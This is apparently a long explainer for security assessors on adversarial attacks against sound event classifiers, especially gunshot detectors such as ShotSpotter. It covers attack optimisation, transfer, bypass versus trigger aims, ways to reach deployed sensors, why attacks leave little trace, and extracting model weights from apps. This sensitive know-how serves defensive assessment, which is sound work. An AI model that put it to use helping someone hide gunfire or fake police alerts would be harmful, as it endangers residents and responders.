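# Attacks on deployed sound event classifiers, and what an attacker can do without access to the model

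## How sound event classifiers work and how they can be fooled

A sound event classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns labels such as "gunshot", "dog bark" or "siren" to a stretch of audio. Unlike speech recognition, which transcribes words, it identifies what made the sound. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) lists the uses of these classifiers as detecting gunfire and explosions for surveillance, recognising car horns in self-driving cars, filtering harmful videos and cataloguing large music libraries. As with other neural networks, a small, carefully chosen change to the input can make a classifier output the wrong label, even though a person hears more or less the same sound.

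A year later, much the same group, based at Queen Mary University of London and the music-technology company ROLI, asked whether a change computed on one model also fools another. In *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers need to get better at this kind of transfer to understand the threats that classifiers will face in the real world. An outsider usually cannot access the model inside an installed gunshot alarm, so they have to develop the attack on another model. Keeping the installed model secret protects very little if the resulting audio fools it too. If the audio fails to transfer, most laboratory attacks are weak evidence about the installed alarm. The 2020 experiments used research models and clips from a public dataset, not installed systems, so the claim about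 deployment needs evidence from elsewhere.

### From waveform to label

This section follows a two-second recording of a gunshot through VGG13, the model on which Subramanian and colleagues crafted their attacks. VGG13 was trained on FSDKaggle2018, a public collection of roughly 9,000 training clips and 1,600 test clips, each with one of 41 labels. Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues (2018) describe the collection in *General-purpose Tagging of Freesound Audio with AudioSet Labels*. They prepared it for a competition in the DCASE challenge series, which compares systems for analysing everyday sound. The competition's official page, DCASE's *General-purpose audio tagging of Freesound content with AudioSet labels*, lists "knock", "bark" and "keys jangling" among the labels, along with the flute and the cowbell.

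The recording starts as a waveform, a list of numbers that trace air pressure over time. At a sampling rate of 32 kHz, there are 32,000 numbers a second, so the gunshot clip has 64,000. A front end, which is a fixed set of steps that involve no learning, converts them into the network's input, which is closer to a picture.

The front end cuts the waveform into short windows of 1,024 samples, or 32 milliseconds. Each window begins 512 samples after the last (the "hop"), so neighbouring windows overlap by half. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the front end fades each window towards zero at its edges to avoid artefacts, and that without overlap the faded parts would contribute little to the analysis. A Fourier transform then measures the strength of each frequency in the window, giving 513 values spaced about 31 Hz apart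 from zero to 16 kHz. The results from about 125 windows are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

The next step merges the 513 frequencies into 64 mel bands. The mel scale is based on experiments in which listeners judged which pitches sounded equally far apart, and it divides low frequencies much more finely than high ones. With the formula McLoughlin and colleagues use, mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), the centres of the lowest bands are about 35 Hz apart and those of the highest are more than 750 Hz apart.

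Finally, the front end takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 unit of energy to 10 is as large as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. An attacker can therefore change the network's input a lot by adding a little energy where the recording has almost none.

After rescaling, the gunshot's log-mel spectrogram is a grid of 64 by 125, or 8,000 numbers. VGG13's convolutional layers pass small filters across this grid to pick up local patterns, such as a sudden burst across all frequencies, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The last layer outputs a raw score, or logit, for each of the 41 labels. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model picks the label with the highest probability. VGG13 labeled 81% of the test clips correctly, and the best of the study's five models labeled 90% correctly.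 These figures matter to an assessor because even the best model mislabeled one test clip in ten without an attack.

These settings are still typical. *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification* (Casciotti and Mesaros, 2026) uses the same sampling rate, window and number of mel bands, with a 320-sample hop and ten-second clips. But there is no standard front end. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a newer type of network, takes 16 kHz audio and 128 mel bands in the configuration that *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) describes. One of the five models in the 2020 study works on the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram. Clip length also varies. *DCASE 2018 Challenge Surrey Cross-Task convolutional neural network baseline* (2018), which covers the same 41-label task, pads or splits recordings of 0.3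 to 30 seconds into two-second pieces.

### Classification and detection

VGG13 gives one answer for the whole clip. Sound event detection is the harder task of also marking when each event starts and ends. *Sound Event Detection* (Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues, 2021) describes the output as a grid with one row per type of sound and one column per short stretch of time. Several sounds can be active at once, so the network gives each label its own probability, and the system compares each probability with a threshold, often simply 0.5. Clean-up rules then remove events too short to be plausible and fill small gaps. Some classifiers, including the model of Casciotti and Mesaros, also allow several labels per clip and use separate probabilities in the same way, but they don't mark when each sound occurs. *Revisiting SSL for sound event detection* (2025) treats detection as two jobs, recognising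 which sounds are present and then finding their boundaries.

To attack a detection model, an attacker must also avoid disturbing the parts of the output they don't want to change. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of deleting "door open" from the grid and inserting "dog barking" while leaving every other cell unchanged. When they ran an older attack, designed for speech-to-text systems, on a detection model, it succeeded on 91% of the intended changes but also altered about 12% of the region they wanted to preserve. Implausible output of that kind can reveal an attack. Results from whole-clip classifiers therefore don't automatically apply to systems that report times.

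### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or generated to make a model give the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported them for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. The problem persists, and a recent paper concludes that it affects most convolutional networks (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

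Researchers adapted both the networks used in audio classifiers and the attacks on them from image recognition. But as McLoughlin and colleagues point out, a cat remains a cat wherever it appears in a photograph, whereas a pattern that moves up the frequency axis of a spectrogram can become a different sound. Findings about image classifiers therefore may not hold for sound classifiers and need to be tested on them.

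*Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) distinguishes two ways of making adversarial audio. In a perturbation attack, the attacker makes a small change to an existing recording. In a synthesis attack, the attacker generates new recordings, for example of slightly different gunshots, and looks for one that the model misclassifies. In both cases the result must still be a valid example of the original sound, so a gunshot distorted until nobody could recognise it does not count.

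Torp and colleagues also name two aims. A bypass hides an event from the system, and a trigger makes the system report an event that did not happen. These aims correspond only loosely to the technical distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose. A trigger has to be targeted, since a gunfire alarm goes off only when the model outputs "gunshot" or a similar label. For a bypass, an untargeted attack may be enough, depending on which wrong label the model outputs. Changing "gunshot" to "fireworks" hides the shot from a system that ignores fireworks, but not from one that sends a guard to investigate both.

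### How an attacker finds the change

Most of the early work on sound uses a method from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Write x for the original recording, δ for the added change and t for the label the attacker has chosen. The attacker wants the smallest δ for which the model labels x + δ as t. Standard optimisation methods handle that badly, because a label is all or nothing: it stays put as δ grows and then flips, and gives no hint beforehand of which direction helps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the all-or-nothing condition with a penalty f that shrinks gradually, and minimise the sum

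size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

where c is a constant that sets how much the penalty counts. In the version that Subramanian and colleagues use, the penalty is the highest logit among all the other labels minus the logit of t, or zero once t is in front. Suppose the gunshot clip has a logit of 6.0 for "gunshot" and 2.5 for "knock", and the attacker wants "knock". The penalty starts at 3.5. It falls as the two scores approach each other, and it reaches zero at the point where the label is about to flip.

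The search uses gradients. Every step from waveform to logit is ordinary arithmetic, so an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each of the 64,000 samples would reduce the sum. The attacker adjusts all the samples slightly, recalculates, and repeats this thousands of times. Earlier work on music altered the spectrogram and then had to reconstruct a waveform from it. Subramanian and colleagues also send the gradient back through the front end, so the result is a playable recording.

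In Carlini and Wagner's tests on images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked when the constant c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always worked but made larger changes than necessary, so they search for roughly the smallest c that succeeds. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues put more weight on speed and stopped early, when the change exceeded a set loudness, when the wrong label's probability exceeded 0.95, or after 5,000 steps. An attacker willing to spend more time could probably have succeeded with quieter changes.

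In a 2019 study by Subramanian and colleagues, untargeted attacks of this type with full access to the model succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, across five models and 246 clips. The new labels followed no pattern that a listener would recognise. Changing a clip's label from cello to violin took about as large a change to the audio as changing it to snare drum, which suggests that the attack exploits something in the models other than the similarity between sounds.

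### How loud the change is

Researchers usually measure the size of a change by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), where the "signal" is the original sound and the "noise" is whatever the attacker added. *SirenAttack* (Du et al., 2019) gives the usual formula, SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the original / power of the change), in decibels. A higher SNR means the change is quieter relative to the original. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, each 20 dB increase in SNR means the change has one-tenth the amplitude for the same original sound.

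| SNR | Amplitude of the change, relative to the sound | Power of the change, relative to the sound | Where the figure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% | Loudness limit in the 2020 study |
| 29 dB | 3.5% | 0.13% | Typical attack in the 2020 study |
| 50 dB | 0.3% | 0.001% | Typical untargeted attack in the 2019 study |

The gap between the two studies is probably due to their attacks' different goals. The untargeted attacks of 2019 only had to reach the nearest wrong label, while those of 2020 had to reach a randomly chosen label and then continued raising its probability towards 0.95.

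Very high SNRs deserve some suspicion. The 2019 study reports average SNRs of 93 to 109 dB for its targeted attacks between musical instruments. A change at 105 dB is smaller than the step between neighbouring values in an ordinary 16-bit recording, so saving the file in that format would round nearly all of it away. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with images, whose pixel values must be whole numbers, and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

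Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does not measure what people hear. Du and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from the recording industry's trade body that noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB to go unnoticed, but *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites research showing that SNR does not directly reflect human perception. Part of the reason is that SNR is averaged over the whole clip. The 2019 study shows a glockenspiel recording in which the attack added noise to the silence at the end, where no other sound masks it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played people speech altered with a method meant to be both inaudible and robust, and 83% of the listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean recordings. SNR is meaningless for a synthesis attack because there is no original recording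 to compare with.

### Transfer

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients through the target model, the one they want to fool. They usually can't do this with an installed system, but they can try a transfer attack, in which they craft the audio on a substitute model they control and then play or submit it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that a change made for one image network could fool a second network trained on different pictures, and Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used the effect against commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

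The transfer rate is the share of attacks that also fool the target model, counting only attacks that worked on the substitute and only clips that the target labels correctly when they are clean. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 clips and succeeds on the substitute with 900. The target labels 800 of those 900 correctly in their clean form and gets 200 of the 800 wrong after they are altered, so the transfer rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%. Leaving out the clips that the target gets wrong anyway avoids counting its ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. In this example, the attacker's chance of success with a clip picked at random is lower, at 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

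Subramanian and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the share of attacks that make the target model output the same wrong label as the substitute. The looser kind of transfer is often enough for a bypass, but a trigger generally needs the stricter kind, because the target model has to output the label that sets off the alarm.

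## Establish what the system decides and who gains from an error

The harm from a wrong label depends on what people do with it. Police may send a patrol car across a city in response to a "gunshot" label, or the label may only tag a video in an archive, so the same attack on the same model can be serious in one installation and trivial in another. Before looking at attacks, an assessor should find out who acts on the label and whether anyone listens to the audio first. The system's ordinary mistakes also matter because they are the baseline for judging how much worse an attacker could make things.

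### From a bang to a police alert

ShotSpotter, which listens for outdoor gunfire, is a good first example because its maker, SoundThinking, is a listed company and has to describe the product to investors. According to SoundThinking's quarterly report (*Form 10-Q*), its customers at the end of June 2026 were 171 cities and 21 universities and corporations.

SoundThinking's 2024 annual report, *Form 10-K*, describes the steps between a bang and an alert. The company typically installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. Each sensor filters out background noise such as traffic and detects sudden, impulsive sounds. It measures features of each pulse, such as sharpness, duration and how quickly the sound rises and decays, and sends them to a server with its location, the exact time and the direction of the sound. The server checks whether at least three sensors picked up the same pulse and, if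 so, calculates the source from the arrival times and angles. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor that registers the bang half a second after another is about 170 metres further from the source.

A machine classifier then judges what the sound was, using the pulse features, the distance to the source and pattern matching. SoundThinking periodically retrains it on a database of gunfire and other bangs. The classifier discards sounds that are obviously not gunfire, and no reviewer hears them. The rest go to the company's Incident Review Center, where staff listen around the clock and alert the police only if they judge the sound to be gunfire. The alert typically goes out within 45 seconds.

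ShotSpotter combines signal processing, a learned classifier and human judgement. An attack that works on VGG13, which takes only one log-mel spectrogram as input, has not been shown to work on a system that also compares data from several sensors and includes human review.

It is less clear how much protection the reviewers add. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Respond FAQ* (2021) credits the review centre, which the company created in the early 2010s, with a significant improvement in accuracy. But according to company comments quoted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, reviewers agreed with the classifier more than 90% of the time. That could mean that the classifier is good, or that people with less than a minute to decide tend to go along with it. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist quoted in the same article, warned that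 people are more likely to make mistakes when they work under great pressure.

Once a reviewer approves an alert, officers receive the location and the number of shots on their phones. In 16 cities, SoundThinking has also linked the alerts to drones. A label can also have consequences long afterwards, because SoundThinking keeps a short recording of each incident indefinitely as possible evidence. Its forensic staff have testified in more than 300 cases.

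### Systems with fewer checks

Phoenix uses a different product, FireFLY. In December 2026 the city council voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years to keep using the police department's 291 sensors (Buchanan, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026). According to the maker's website, FireFLY uses a machine-learning classifier for gunshot-like sounds and lets police listen to the audio in near-real time. A ShotSpotter reviewer approves the sound before police are alerted, but for FireFLY an assessor would need to find out whether officers listen to the audio before they set off.

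Some designs send alerts without waiting for a person to confirm them. *A Deep Learning-Based Gunshot Detection IoT System with Enhanced Security Features* (Khan, 2025) describes a wall-mounted prototype for schools and offices that alerts security guards and police within a second of a shot. Khan treats the wait for human confirmation as a weakness of a rival camera-based product. The classifier was 99% accurate on Khan's dataset, but continuous listening requires very high accuracy. A detector that judges a new one-second clip every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so one false alarm in every 10,000 decisions would mean eight or nine false alarms a day.

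A second sensor can partly replace a reviewer. Khan describes AmberBox, a commercial indoor gunshot detector, as combining sound with infrared sensors that detect muzzle flash. If the device needs both signals to raise an alarm, altered audio alone cannot trigger it. But requiring both also makes the detector easier to bypass, because an attacker only has to suppress one.

Gunshots are only one use. Su and colleagues also mention industrial monitoring, healthcare and smart cities, and SoundThinking has begun pilots of a system that listens for sniper fire at electricity substations. The costs of an error differ from one use to the next:

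| Use | Who acts on the label | Cost of a missed event | Cost of a false event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunshot detection | Police or security guards | Help arrives later, or never | Officers search for a shooting that did not happen |
| Glass-break detection at home | The resident or an alarm company | A burglar gains time | A needless call-out, and perhaps an owner who switches the alarm off |
| Industrial monitoring | Control-room staff or an automatic shutdown | A fault gets worse | Production stops for no reason |
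| Moderation of uploads | Filtering software or a moderator | Harmful material stays online | The platform blocks harmless material |
| Alerts for deaf users | The user | The user may not learn of a fire alarm | The user may start to ignore alerts |

Deaf users cannot check an alert by listening, whereas in the other cases a person could in principle play the recording back.

Some products in these categories use fixed rules instead of a learned classifier. A simple glass-break sensor, for example, may check for a low thud followed by high-frequency shattering. An attacker might fool those rules with some other sound, but results on neural networks provide little evidence of how easy that would be. The assessor has to ask the maker which kind of system the product uses.

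### How often the systems fail without an attacker

New York City has published unusually detailed figures on ShotSpotter. In 2024, New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined what officers found when they responded to alerts. In June 2023 there were 940:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed: police found evidence such as casings, video, a witness or a victim | 122 | 13% |
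| Unconfirmed: police found no evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded: the sound was something else, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

Even if only one officer responded to each alert, police spent 427 hours on the 818 alerts they did not confirm, or about half an hour per alert. In the other months the auditors sampled, police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts.

SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* gives very different figures, with an accuracy of 97% for 2019 to 2021 and a false-positive rate below 0.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the company counts false positives. It counts those that customers report, and a police department that finds an empty street often cannot tell whether someone fired a gun there. Based on the New York figures, the share of false alerts in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%. Even 5% is ten times the company's 0.5%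 limit, although the New York range covers only one city and one month.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) objected to the auditors' measure because later evidence may confirm an alert that officers could not confirm at the time. But the department does not record such cases, so nobody can check how common they are. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), by the head of forensic science at the Cook County Public Defender's office, argues that the company's accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. Public defenders have an interest in challenging this kind of evidence, but the New York audit did not settle the question in the company's favour.

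For missed shootings, the NYPD's contract sets a target of 90% on this formula:

alerts / (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect. A false negative is one that the system detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. The monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022 add up to 1,518 alerts, 156 missed incidents and 57 false negatives, so alerts make up 88% of the combined total.

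The formula inflates the system's score by treating every alert as a real shooting. A fairer comparison would count only confirmed shootings in both the numerator and the denominator. Police confirmed 17% and 20% of the city's alerts in the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled. If those rates held in Manhattan, ShotSpotter detected very roughly 55% to 59% of the borough's confirmed shootings. Manhattan was the worst borough, and in the first half of 2023 all five boroughs scored above 90% on the contract's formula.

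A shooter who wants to go undetected may not need to fool the classifier, since nearly three-quarters of the failures in Manhattan happened before any classifier or reviewer was involved. SoundThinking attributed undetected shots to noise, the type of construction and the density of buildings. *Police Technology*, from Illinois's criminal justice research agency (ICJIA), adds that the system generally cannot detect shots indoors or from a gun with a silencer.

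Failing to detect a shot also matters less if somebody calls the police. In June 2023, New York officers responded to ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds faster on average than to emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. When nobody calls, the alert may be the only notice the police get. SoundThinking cites an analysis of its own and its customers' data in which residents did not report about 80% of detected gunshots.

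### Who gains from a bypass or a trigger

A bypass helps someone who is about to make a noise and wants no response to it, such as a burglar breaking a window, or someone uploading a recording that a filter would block. A trigger helps someone who wants a response, perhaps to draw police away from another part of town or send armed officers to a particular address. Someone could also set off so many false alarms that the owner stops trusting the system. People who live nearby suffer much of the harm, and critics of ShotSpotter already worry that false alerts lead to over-policing in minority neighbourhoods.

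In laboratory tests, raising a false alarm is easier than hiding a real event. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras tested both kinds of attack on a classifier that sorted sounds into urban background, gunshots and car crashes with 99.1% accuracy. The best attack for raising false alarms succeeded almost every time, while the best attack for hiding a gunshot or crash succeeded about 15% of the time, and only at the strongest setting. Ntalampiras suggests that loud, abrupt sounds are hard to smooth over. The attacks also tended to add energy to the spectrogram more than they distorted what was already there, which makes it easier to imitate an event than to erase one.

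These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker, since Ntalampiras altered the spectrograms directly and left room echo and transfer to other models for later work. Hiding an event is also not always this difficult. Su and colleagues developed a method that can insert or delete events, and achieved 82% of the intended changes on one detection model and 92% on another. They had white-box access to both models, and on the second the added sound had about a fifth of the amplitude of the original. A gunshot may be harder to hide than quieter household sounds.

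ShotSpotter's review step changes which aim is easier for an attacker, because a person listens to the sounds the classifier flags. If an attacker alters the sound of a motorcycle so that the classifier labels it a gunshot, the reviewer still hears a motorcycle and can dismiss the alert. To get past the reviewer, the attacker needs a sound that people also mistake for gunfire. People sometimes mistake ordinary fireworks for gunfire, so adversarial examples add little to what a hoaxer can already do.

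If the classifier discards a gunshot, no person reviews it, so an attacker only has to fool the classifier. But the classifier sends every doubtful case to a reviewer, so the attack has to make the gunshot seem obviously harmless. In WTTW News' *What's the Human Role in ShotSpotter Gunfire Detection System?*, the company's chief executive says the filter removes only sounds that it has "100% confidence" are not gunfire. The 57 false negatives in Manhattan show that the software and reviewers together dismiss some real shootings, though the audit does not separate the software's errors from the reviewers'.

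### One chance or many

The number of attempts available to the attacker can matter as much as the success rate. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time. A burglar who relies on it has one chance to hide the sound of a breaking window, and nine times out of ten the alarm goes off. A hoaxer who wants to set off the alarm can try again the next evening, because a failed attempt triggers no alarm and may go unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, the hoaxer is more likely than not to have succeeded by the seventh.

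A shopkeeper who worries about break-ins might therefore find a 10% success rate reassuring, but a school where a single false alarm brings armed police should not. ShotSpotter's reviewers make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker, since they may notice a run of odd sounds from one address. A fully automatic detector lacks this protection unless somebody checks its records.

With uploaded files, however, an attacker can repeat attempts to bypass a filter as easily as attempts to trigger a detection. They can alter a blocked recording and upload it again unless the platform limits attempts or closes the account.

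### Three ways in

The attacker's sound can reach the classifier through the air, in an uploaded file or through a tampered audio stream.

**Sound in the room.** The attacker plays a sound near the microphone, or outdoors near the sensors, and cannot control how echoes and other noises affect it on the way. ShotSpotter is harder to attack this way because it uses many sensors. It has 15 to 25 per square mile, which would be about 320 to 420 metres apart if evenly spaced, and on average six to eight of them pick up a gunshot. A trigger has to be loud enough to reach at least three. In a bypass, if the gunshot and the added sound come from different places, the delay between them differs from one sensor to the next, so an added sound that fits the gunshot at one sensor may not fit it at another.

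A single indoor device is more exposed. An earlier version of Khan's detector raised false alarms on quiet gunshots like those from televisions and games. Khan traced the problem to the model, which didn't use loudness, and added it as an input. This should help against a television at normal volume, but less against someone with a powerful loudspeaker.

When an attacker uploads a file, their changes reach the platform exactly as computed, although the platform may compress or resample the file before classifying it. Most laboratory results come from digital files, so they apply more directly to uploads than to sound in a room.

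An attacker who breaks into the device or its network connection can alter the audio between the microphone and the classifier. The same attacker could also replace the audio with a recording of a quiet room, so a subtle adversarial change is worth making only if a person or another system is checking the stream.

An attacker may be able to bypass the classifier by sending a false "gunshot" message that appears to come from the device, in which case it does not matter how robust the model is. The earlier version of Khan's system had several security and privacy weaknesses, and the new one adds encrypted messages and stronger authentication. An assessor should therefore check the device's ordinary security before spending much time on adversarial examples.

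### Why an attack could go unnoticed

Su and colleagues describe a hypothetical break-in in which an intruder hides the sound of a forced door or breaking glass. Their results and those of Ntalampiras come from research models. Other researchers have tested noise on a commercial product, Google's Nest home devices, but only in experiments. It is hard to tell whether anyone has used such an attack on an installed system, because the usual records would not show it.

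If an attacker triggered a false gunshot alert in New York, officers would arrive, find no casings or witnesses, and record the alert as unconfirmed. There were 771 unconfirmed alerts in June 2023. The audit's categories do not include deliberate deception, and an officer in an empty street would have little reason to suspect it.

A successful bypass leaves even less evidence. The police learn of the shot only if someone calls or a patrol comes across it, and the shooting then counts as a missed incident or a false negative. Manhattan averaged about 18 such misses a month in 2022. An investigator would need the original audio to find out whether someone had tampered with the sound, but SoundThinking deletes sensor audio after 30 hours, except for the short recordings it keeps of incidents. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

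A controlled trial can reveal more, because the testers know which sounds they made. Chicago, which dropped ShotSpotter in 2024, could run one. In October 2026 the city planned to test gunshot detection in six police districts, partly to check vendors' claims independently (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). The city's letter about the trial emphasises effectiveness, reliability and privacy. Testers could add sounds designed to mislead the classifier, but they may have little time, because in November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

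## Establish what access the attacker has

Anyone designing a misleading sound for a particular product, whether a burglar or a tester in a trial like Chicago's, first needs a way to learn how its classifier responds. With white-box access, they have the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. With query access, they can submit audio and see the output, which may be a score for every label or only the winning label. With neither, they can only attempt a transfer attack. A success rate means little unless the assessor knows which kind of access the attacker had. In 2019 the same researchers, working with the same five models, reported success rates of 99.5% with white-box access and at most 10% with transfer attacks.

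Much depends on where the classifier runs:

| Where the classifier runs | Example | What an outsider can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| In a phone app | An app that alerts deaf users to sounds | The model file, and often white-box access |
| In a device on general sale | A home glass-break alarm | Query access to their own unit, and sometimes the weights |
| On a server that returns scores | A paid audio-tagging service | Scores, up to the service's limit |
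| On a server that accepts or blocks files | A filter for uploads | One yes-or-no answer per upload |
| On a server behind the maker's own sensors | ShotSpotter | Neither the weights nor a direct answer |

These are starting assumptions. An employee who leaks the weights, or an intruder on the maker's servers, can turn any row into white-box access.

### White-box access

An attacker who has the weights also needs the front end's sampling rate, window length and number of mel bands, because the gradient has to pass back through the front end to reach the waveform. They also need the list of labels to know which output stands for "gunshot".

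Subramanian and colleagues (2019) measured how much this access helps an attacker by comparing four attacks on the same five models and 246 clips. White noise, their baseline, requires no knowledge of the model. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every audio sample up or down by the same small amount, whichever makes the current label less likely. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack recompute the gradient each time they change the clip.

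| Attack | Use of the gradient | Labels changed | Average SNR on each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | None | 21% | 20 dB |
| Fast gradient sign | One step | 31% | 20 dB |
| DeepFool | Many steps | 99.9% | 42–55 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner | Many steps | 99.5% | 46–56 dB |

An attack that uses the gradient once succeeds only ten percentage points more often than plain noise of the same loudness. Using the gradient repeatedly is what makes the attack effective. The Carlini–Wagner attack does this, and it failed in only six of 1,230 attempts, with changes between a twentieth and a sixtieth of the noise's amplitude.

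Five of those six failures were on the one model that takes the raw waveform as input, and that model also required the loudest changes. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that raw-audio models might be more robust. Even if they are, an owner would gain little by switching, because the attack still worked on this one 98% of the time.

The two successful attacks also differ in how convincingly they change the label. After DeepFool, the wrong label had an average probability of 0.35 and the original label still had 0.25. After the Carlini–Wagner attack, the figures were 0.71 and 0.02. If an alarm sounds only when "gunshot" has a probability above 0.5, a typical DeepFool result would be too weak to trigger a false alarm. Either attack would be enough to stop a real gunshot from triggering the alarm, because both push the original label's probability well below the threshold.

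Ntalampiras's experiment on gunshots and car crashes also belongs under white-box access, although the paper describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model. All four attacks rely on gradients, and Ntalampiras describes no substitute model, so the gradients presumably came from the surveillance classifier itself. The attacks succeeded in hiding a gunshot or crash 15% of the time and in causing a false alarm nearly every time. Both rates are best cases for the attacker, who would probably do worse without access to the model.

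It is unclear why hiding an event was so much harder here than changing a label was in 2019. Ntalampiras's model had only three labels, for very different sounds, and the recordings came from professional sound-effects libraries, so the classes may be further apart. The attacks also had to produce one particular label, "background", whereas any of 40 wrong labels counted as a success in 2019.

### Newer white-box attacks

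Against detection models, Su and colleagues use one term for the cells of the output grid they want to change and another for the cells they want to preserve. Their attack, Mirage when it inserts an event and Mute when it deletes one, searches for the added sound that minimises

adversarial loss + α · preservation loss

The adversarial loss stays high until the chosen cells match what the attacker wants, for example until the model stops reporting "door open" between the third and sixth seconds. The preservation loss rises whenever any other cell moves away from its value on the clean recording. The constant α sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping those other cells unchanged, and Su and colleagues set it to 10 for one model and 50 for the other. They also restrict the added sound to the seconds they want to edit.

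The preservation loss lowers the attack's success rate but cuts unintended changes by more than half. On the older of the two models, a convolutional recurrent network (CRNN), the attack made 82% of the intended changes and altered 5% of the other cells, compared with 91% and 12% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ATST-SED, a newer transformer-based model, it made 92% of the intended changes and altered 0.7% of the other cells, compared with 99% and 3.6%. With three edits per clip instead of one, the success rate did not fall on either model (83% on the CRNN and 97% on ATST-SED), but the added sound was louder.

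Su and colleagues' headline figures are higher than these, at 94.56% and 99.11%, but they are easy to misread. They measure "editing precision", the share of all cells in the grid that end up as the attacker wants, including those the attacker wants left alone. The edited cells make up only about 2% of the grid for the first model and 3% for the second, calculated from the three published rates, so an attack that did nothing would score about 98% and 97%. The success rate and the rate of unintended changes together are a much better guide.

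Their comparison of the two models has a similar problem. They conclude that the older network is more robust, possibly because of how it combines models. But they let the attack on ATST-SED add a sound with a peak 2.5 times as high as in the attack on the older network, so some of the gap in robustness comes from the attack settings.

They also tried four simple defences that alter the audio before it reaches the model. Downsampling discards the highest frequencies by reducing the sampling rate, for example from 44.1 to 16 kHz, and then restoring it. Smoothing replaces each audio sample with the mean or median of three neighbouring ones.

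| Defence | Intended changes made, CRNN | Intended changes made, ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% |
| Downsampling | 72% | 51% |
| Added random noise | 80% | 81% |
| Mean smoothing | 71% | 63% |
| Median smoothing | 76% | 57% |

In the best result for the defender, the attack still succeeds about half the time. The test conditions also favour the defender, because the attack did not account for the defences. All the measurements are of attacked audio, so they don't show how many real events the system would miss if its owner blurred all incoming audio.

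The other recent attack replaces the step-by-step search with a trained network. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) use a neural audio codec, a pair of networks that compress a clip about 320-fold into a set of numbers and turn those numbers back into sound. A third network, the generator, adjusts the compressed numbers according to the label the attacker wants, and the codec decodes the result into an altered recording. The attacker needs the target model's gradients to train the generator. After training, each new clip takes only one pass through the networks.

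The researchers tested the generator on UrbanSound8K, a public collection of street sounds with ten labels, including gunshots and sirens. The classifier, a pretrained network adapted to those labels, was 86% accurate on clean clips. The generator made the classifier output the chosen wrong label 97% of the time and took about 4 milliseconds per clip. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 92% of the time and took about 6 seconds per clip, even though the researchers limited it to 50 steps.

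Four milliseconds is fast enough to alter audio on its way from a microphone to a classifier, if the attacker has already broken into the stream. But the generator worked on whole clips, which last up to four seconds in UrbanSound8K. An attacker who used it unmodified would have to hold back the audio for that long, and a monitoring system might notice the delay. Bhattacharya and colleagues report neither an SNR nor a listening test for these clips, so their results don't show how audible the changes are.

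Neither group tested whether its attack transfers to another model. Bhattacharya and colleagues list this as future work. Both attacks are therefore evidence about an installed product only if the attacker can obtain that product's model.

### Getting hold of the weights

Attackers can often extract the model from a phone app. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, cites a survey by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps that use machine learning did not protect their models at all. The researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did, so the models in about 80% of all the apps could be obtained.

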